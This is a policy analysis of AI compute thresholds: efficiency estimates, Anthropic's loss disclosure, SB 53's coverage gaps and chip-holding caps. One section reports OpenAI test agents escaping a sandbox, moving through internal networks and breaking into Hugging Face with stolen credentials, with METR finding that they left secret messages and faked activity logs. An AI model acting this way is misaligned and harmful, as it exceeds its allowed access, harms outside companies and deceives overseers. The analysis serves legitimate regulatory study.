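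C = k × ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average across the three was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b can be calculated for other models, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

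The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because it depends on few model families. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. If Ho and colleagues follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to ninefold. They also assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which they didn't have enough data to test.

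MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025, and includes gains from post-training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which makes later models look like enormous improvements. This is a good objection to using 60-fold as a measure of how fast the best methods improve. But a legal threshold is affected by how soon someone can match a given model with much less compute, even if the original developer used more than necessary.

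The table shows how different rates would change the number of operations needed for a capability that takes 10^26 today. The lowest rate comes from an older estimate for pretraining alone.

| Yearly gain | What the estimate follows | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Most capable models | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
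| 9-fold | Models with the best algorithms | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | Cheapest model at each level, low estimate | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | Cheapest model at each level, high estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |

These estimates all use models from 2025 or earlier, and progress seems to have sped up since. After examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, the evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic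 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Larger training runs also lower loss, so this doesn't translate directly into a new efficiency estimate, but the sixfold estimate may well be too low for 2026.

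### How much of the frontier is compute?

Training compute could remain a good guide to which models lead even as algorithms improve, if leading developers also keep making their training runs much larger. Mertens and colleagues found roughly this for models released between October 2022 and March 2025, attributing 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute.

That share may be somewhat too high. They report that compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000 between the early top model, Llama 2 70B, and the later one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations by the parameter formula, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, eight times as many as Grok 4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but this estimate looks implausible, and if it is too high, it would exaggerate the role of compute.

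Ho and colleagues' results imply a more even split between training compute and better algorithms and data. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, of which better algorithms and data would account for about 0.3. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler report.

Below the frontier, compute predicts much less. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much performance out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute could be badly wrong about its abilities.

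### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses since its first Claude model. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

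*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used much less. These totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a later clarification from McCandlish.

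Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast in recent years that they account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. A chip shortage probably does not fully explain the small runs, since the Amazon site that Anthropic uses could in principle reach 10^26 in about four days. But Anthropic also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so it could not use them all to train one model.

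Anthropic did not say which models were below 10^26 or give their totals. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that because Anthropic said only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guesses that the models below 10^26 include several versions of the smaller Opus. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission often counts. If a small model learned from a larger one, its total wouldn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

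The disclosure shows that some Claude models were at the frontier when Anthropic released them but were below 10^26, the threshold three US states use to define a frontier model. It doesn't establish that the most capable Claude model was below that threshold.

### Similar pretraining, different abilities

Algorithmic efficiency weakens the link between compute and loss. Kaplan's figures show that the link between loss and capability is also weak, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. The table gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported by 机器之心. The last column gives scores on the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025, at the highest reasoning settings they list.

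| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | 2025 benchmark scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

Losses are comparable only within a company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different text.

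GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. On the 2025 scale, the gap is 0.74 units, or about 16 months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but is less capable. As Kaplan argues, a limit based on pretraining loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

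This comparison is about loss, and a law can include reinforcement learning in its compute total, as California's does. That helps, but the total can still rank models in the wrong order. An analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, concludes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the 2025 scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress.

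Heim and Koessler recognized in 2024 that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advised counting only the compute used in pretraining, the one part of training that the scaling laws described. That advice was reasonable when most leading models had similar post-training, but it is harder to defend for reasoning models. Epoch AI found that, on at least some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

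### Distillation and longer thinking

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a very small amount of distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, from 27% to 50%.

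At 40% of peak speed, that training took about 10^19 operations, compared with roughly 3.5 × 10^24 for Qwen's pretraining. Qwen had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to reason at length. Even so, the new model's total is almost the same as Qwen's, and it excludes the compute used to train Gemini. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because such extra compute distorts the relationship between a model's own training total and its capability.

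The same experiment shows the effect of inference. When the model was about to finish reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked it from stopping and added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself. With no further training, its score rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers on a competition with only 30 problems. The gains levelled off after a few extensions. The result is small, but it isolates the effect of inference from that of training, which a comparison between GPT-4o and o1 doesn't do.

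What a model can do depends partly on how much compute its users use to run it, which a training-compute total doesn't include. A medium-sized model that works on a problem for an hour might give better results than a larger one that answers immediately.

### What small runs still can't do

Small training runs can match old models, but not the best current ones. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period their data covers, to about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. A single H100 could perform that many in about 10 weeks. But models had first reached this score by January 2023, and the leading models had since improved far beyond it.

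Anthropic's disclosure does not suggest that frontier runs are tiny. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might match it with 10^26. Even the lower figure is ten thousand times MIRI's approval threshold of 10^22. With a sixfold efficiency gain each year, it would take about five years for 10^22 operations to do what 10^26 do now, or a little over two years with a 60-fold gain.

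Distillation doesn't remove the need for large training runs. The student model needs a capable teacher and usually starts from a well-trained model, and someone has to train both. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to spread an ability to other models, but it is less clear that distillation can produce an ability no existing model has.

More training compute also helps when the methods stay the same. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. If two developers have the same good algorithms, the one with the larger cluster should still build the more capable model.

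Developers also need compute to find better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In the model used in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), progress depends on research labour, human or AI, raised to the power 0.55 and on research compute raised to the power 0.45. Under this model, a company that doubled its research compute and kept its labour the same would progress about 37% faster.

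METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this compute accounts for part of the acceleration. His exact split is uncertain because it depends on assumed exponents, but researchers probably could not test many more ideas without more compute.

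Training totals mostly leave out research experiments. The European Commission, for example, excludes exploratory ones. A company could run thousands of experiments on 100,000 chips and then train its final model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The final total would reflect little of that experimentation, and the number of chips would be a better indication of how quickly the company could improve on the result.

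## What have the legal thresholds caught and missed, and can they be repaired?

The legal thresholds have caught a small but growing number of models, though their record with dangerous events is poorer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials said the state's frontier-model law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident was enough to exclude it, so a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable. Lawmakers could fix the definition fairly easily. The compute threshold is harder to fix, because it has to rise over time to track the leading models but fall to track dangerous abilities.

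### How many models are above 10^25 and 10^26

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26. The first above 10^26 was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26.

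California can't supply an official count, because developers don't have to tell the state when they pass 10^26 operations. Outside estimates sometimes conflict badly. A Brookings explainer on SB 53 says that no current model meets the threshold and that existing training runs fall several orders of magnitude below it. That can't be right if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is even roughly correct.

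The figures for later dates are projections from 2025:

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Estimates in Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | No figure | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | No figure | Over 200 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

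Kumar and Manning expect the total computing power used for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of all training compute. As the largest training runs grow, the models in this group all come to exceed any fixed threshold, so more new models exceed it each year than the year before.

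Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, and treats models built on the same original training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count once. A regulator that counted every variant would get a higher number. The undercount is worse for small models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, but considered only 156 notable.

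Fewer models may exceed 10^26 than projected. Epoch AI's main scenario assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, but Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26. A lower count would make the threshold less burdensome but also less useful, because it would miss some leading models.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover models it should exclude while missing models it should cover. Suppose that in December 2028 one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the latest methods, and another uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations and methods from 2026. SB 53 would cover only the second model. But if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the first is equivalent to a model trained with more than 3 × 10^27 operations using 2026 methods, about 30 times as many as the second.

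Counting models also overstates how many companies have heavy duties. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies are large frontier developers under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

During an internal test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks so that the result would be accurate, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's internal network to a computer connected to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models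 and datasets, partly by using stolen credentials. They were apparently looking for information that would help them do well in the test.

One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and another was more capable and unreleased. Between 9 and 13 July, the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board for agents and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

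### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He meant the threshold for reporting an incident, not the compute threshold. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

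A developer must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and is a "critical safety incident". The public accounts of the break-in don't include the training compute of either model, so it is unclear whether either was a frontier model.

The second test was probably enough to exclude the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and the financial damage was limited.

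The fourth kind requires no harm, but it has three conditions of its own:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.
- The way it did so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation has since found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

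Lawyers and journalists disagree about the second condition. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena say the condition was at least arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task rather than to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

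That leaves the third condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. An attack that did little damage is far less serious than one that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. A model able to escape and attack a company without instructions could arguably do much more damage next time, but under SB 53 the developer is the first to judge that risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company or regulator often can't make that judgement without the information a report would contain.

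If California had set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, or had no threshold at all, OpenAI could still have relied on the definition of an incident. But if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped and injured someone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it, because the model would be below the compute threshold. California needs to change both the threshold and the definition to close the gap, but the definition is more urgent. New York and Illinois copied that definition, so they have the same problem. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also didn't cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by agents at Anthropic and Meta.

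State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a cost test. If he is right, SB 1047 differed in the duties it attached to large models rather than in how it identified them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI points to the bill's mandatory audits and safety measures.

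California had other ways to get information, though they were slow or depended on OpenAI. Large developers regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's might have mentioned the incident, but only if the company had assessed it as part of such a risk. The Attorney General also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). By then the company had already made the incident public.

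### Changing what companies have to report

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest letting a company send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the incident. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate.

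OpenAI also asked for changes, although it had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as bypassing another company's security and compromising its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). That example closely matches the Hugging Face attack, and the requirement would apply whether or not anyone was injured.

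Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objects that such requirements could protect OpenAI from competitors and would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. His objection is fairly strong against continuous monitoring, which OpenAI itself found expensive, but weak against incident reports, which cost a company little unless its models attack someone.

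### California's November 2026 report

On 18 November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with much broader recommendations. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The main recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are:

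- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies should undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of incident.
- Companies should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

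The recommendation to cover all AI companies is a big change from SB 53, which limits its heaviest duties to a handful of firms. It also addresses Newsom's objection when he vetoed SB 1047, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false reassurance. His main recommendations don't include a new compute threshold.

Taken literally, however, "all AI companies" would include a three-person firm that fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' emails. Independent testing at every stage would be a serious expense for that firm and would probably do little for public safety. Lawmakers would have to define an AI company narrowly or vary the duties between companies, and either way they would again have to decide where to draw a line.

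The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on what a company does, not on the size of its models. It could therefore cover automated research experiments, which training-compute totals mostly leave out. But it would be hard to enforce without a clear definition, because AI already does a growing share of research at leading companies and there is no obvious point at which human input stops.

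These are recommendations, so the legislature would have to turn most of them into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January 2027 to implement them, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California has already passed two laws that could help with verification. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

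### Who checks a company's total?

All the compute thresholds rely on totals that developers calculate themselves, so a developer near a threshold has some freedom in deciding what to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the data counts, as it would in the EU, and 8 × 10^25 if it doesn't. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that its model is below California's threshold.

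A regulator can check part of the calculation from rental records or the company's own hardware. Suppose the records show that a developer used 20,000 H100s for 100 days. With 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10^26 operations at full speed. At the usual 20% to 60% of peak speed, the total would be between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26. The regulator could conclude that the run was well above the EU's threshold and probably, but not certainly, below California's.

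To narrow the range, the regulator would need the developer's records of how efficiently the chips ran and how many were used for this model. Hardware records are best for catching large errors, such as when a company declares 10^25 operations after renting enough chips for 10^27.

For well-known companies, it may matter more whether they keep their safety commitments than whether they count their training compute correctly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group alleged that the company had not implemented the safeguards its own framework required. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026,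 *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator. They do show one benefit of SB 53, which lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published framework. But the state has been slow to settle such questions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

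### Lowering, raising or updating the number

In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a possible federal threshold of 10^25 operations after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations used to train leading models. He thinks it would therefore cover smaller firms and independent developers, who are less able to pay for compliance than the big laboratories.

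Sacks seems to exaggerate the gap. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026 took 5 × 10^26 operations, and Anthropic trained several frontier models with fewer than 10^26. He is right that a well-funded startup could afford a run of 10^25 operations, though few independent developers could. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's peak speed, the computing would cost about $14 million.

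Sacks's objection is much stronger if the same duties apply to everyone above 10^25. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^25 but kept a revenue test like California's, a startup above the threshold would have only the lighter duties.

The main benefit of lowering the threshold to 10^25 is that it would cover efficient models that 10^26 misses, but this benefit would not last long. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. The extra burden may also shrink over time. In April 2025, a threshold of 10^25 covered about 15 times as many models as one of 10^26. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028.

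Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, though the number in any year could range from 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable.

However, one company could raise the threshold for everyone else. If Grok 4 had the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If a competitor then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and future models as large as Grok 4 would no longer be covered, even though they would be no less dangerous. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

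An agency could avoid such jumps by updating the thresholds regularly. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's yearly review is meant to address the growing number of models above the threshold. But that review can only produce recommendations.

An agency with the power to change the threshold would first have to decide what the threshold was for. If the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold annually, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 in two years to keep its position relative to them. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 over the same period to keep covering models as capable as those that take 10^26 operations today. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 700, so an agency told only to keep the threshold "up to date"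 would not know whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to prevent serious harm, the threshold should fall, but it would soon cover too many models to impose heavy duties on them all, unless the agency had another way to tell them apart.

### Testing the company

Lawmakers can also base duties on the company instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part with its $500 million revenue test, but a startup can train a very large model before it has much revenue. Spending on research and development is a better test of whether a company could build a dangerous model. It also covers experiments, which training-compute totals usually leave out.

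A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several such criteria, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that a commission could adjust. The measure has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

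A developer could stay under a spending test of $500 million and still do a great deal of computing. At $2 per H100-hour, that sum would pay for about 28,500 H100s for a year. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for several training runs of the size Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A lower spending limit would cover more developers, but Sacks's objection would apply again.

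Company tests suit duties that concern the whole organisation, such as cybersecurity, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. If a law had required every large AI company to report unauthorized attacks by its models, nobody would have needed to know how much compute GPT-5.6 Sol took to train. But these tests are a poor guide to the risk of any particular model, because a large company may release dozens of harmless models and a small company may fine-tune or distil a dangerous one.

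### Testing the model

Designating models by capability addresses that problem most directly. The EU already lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations, and the California ballot measure has its own capability requirement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom convened after his 2024 veto, also favours combining training compute with other information. Its suggestions include early evaluations of a model's risks and measures of how widely people use it (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*).

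The drawback is that a regulator can't designate a model by its abilities until someone has tested it, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during such a test. Rules on security and monitoring therefore have to apply before the developer knows the results. Companies also have a reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result brings expensive duties. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments to deal with a similar problem.

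Federal proposals are also starting to address particular dangers. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan outlined in November 2026, would set minimum federal rules and add recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. CSIS found that American bills often use a high training-compute threshold. If Congress combined such a threshold with the new risk category, the law could still miss a company that automated its research with many small models.

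### Is the number good enough as a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intended, and that model evaluations are the second stage. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a regulator can examine those models and exempt them. It doesn't answer the complaint that thresholds miss efficient models, because models below the threshold never reach the second stage.

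The defence also depends on a second stage, which the EU has in its procedures for exceptions and designations. SB 53 has neither procedure. California could keep 10^26 as an automatic trigger, let an agency add or remove individual models, and apply incident reporting to every company that spends heavily on AI development. The compute threshold would still give advance notice of the largest training runs, and these companies would have to report attacks by their agents even if the underlying model was trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold.

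## What would a cap on chip holdings catch and miss?

A cap on chip holdings would cover almost all the computing that leading AI companies do, including experiments and other work that training totals leave out. It would be much less reliable at catching groups of a few dozen chips, which MIRI also wants to monitor.

No government has tried capping chip holdings, so some of the evidence is indirect. There are good estimates of how many AI chips exist, who owns them and how much power they use. The evidence on evasion comes from US export controls, which restrict where chips go rather than how many a person may hold. Figures for how quickly a cap would lose its effect are projections.

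### Work that training totals leave out

OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The company split its computing about evenly that year between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

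If OpenAI used half of those chips for R&D for a year, at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, that half would perform about 10^28 operations, a hundred times California's threshold for a frontier model. If most of those operations went to experiments, only a minority would be included in the training totals of the company's finished models, but a cap on holdings would cover the chips however they were used.

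A cap would also apply before a company released anything, and even if it never did. It would cover all the computing used for reinforcement learning, including computing for the separate reward models that the European Commission leaves out of its count. It would also cover inference, which matters if the danger comes from running many copies of a finished model, for example to automate AI research.

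A cap would also count chips that nobody is using for AI yet, which matters because companies can gain access to large amounts of capacity quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A training-compute threshold would not detect the change until Anthropic planned a large enough model. A register of chips would show the capacity both before and after the deal, but it would have to list customers as well as owners to show who was using it.

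Knowing where the chips are doesn't determine what their users are allowed to do with them. MIRI's draft allows runs of up to 10^22 operations without approval. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in about four minutes, so a company could do more than 300 such experiments a day. Inspectors would know that the chips were busy, but they would need the draft's separate restrictions on research to stop the experiments.

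### Why large holdings are easy to find

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were in operation. The total sold roughly tripled that year and would reach about 60 million if it tripled again in 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Google's TPU shipments alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

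Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors with access to these five American companies could therefore monitor most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI also estimates that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

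Even fewer companies make AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex machine used in production. Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

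Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each new chip from the memory factory to its installation in a declared data centre. That seems feasible because there are so few manufacturers, but it would not account for the chips that companies have already sold.

Authorities can find large groups of existing chips by their power and cooling. A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 such chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts, as much as 160,000 average American homes use. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that satellites can spot such sites from their size, heat and power lines. Even a data centre inside a mountain would need a visible supply of energy. If it ran 10,000 chips on diesel, it would use about one tanker truck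 of fuel a day.

These signs get weaker as the groups get smaller. The table assumes that H100s cost $25,000 to $31,000 each and run at 40% of their 16-bit peak. It doubles each chip's 700 watts to allow for cooling and other equipment. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

| Number of H100s | Cost of the chips | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | How easy to find |
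|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.4–0.5 million | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years | Challenging |
| 100 | $2.5–3.1 million | 140 kilowatts | 10 months | 79 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | $25–31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $250–310 million | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months | Probably easy |
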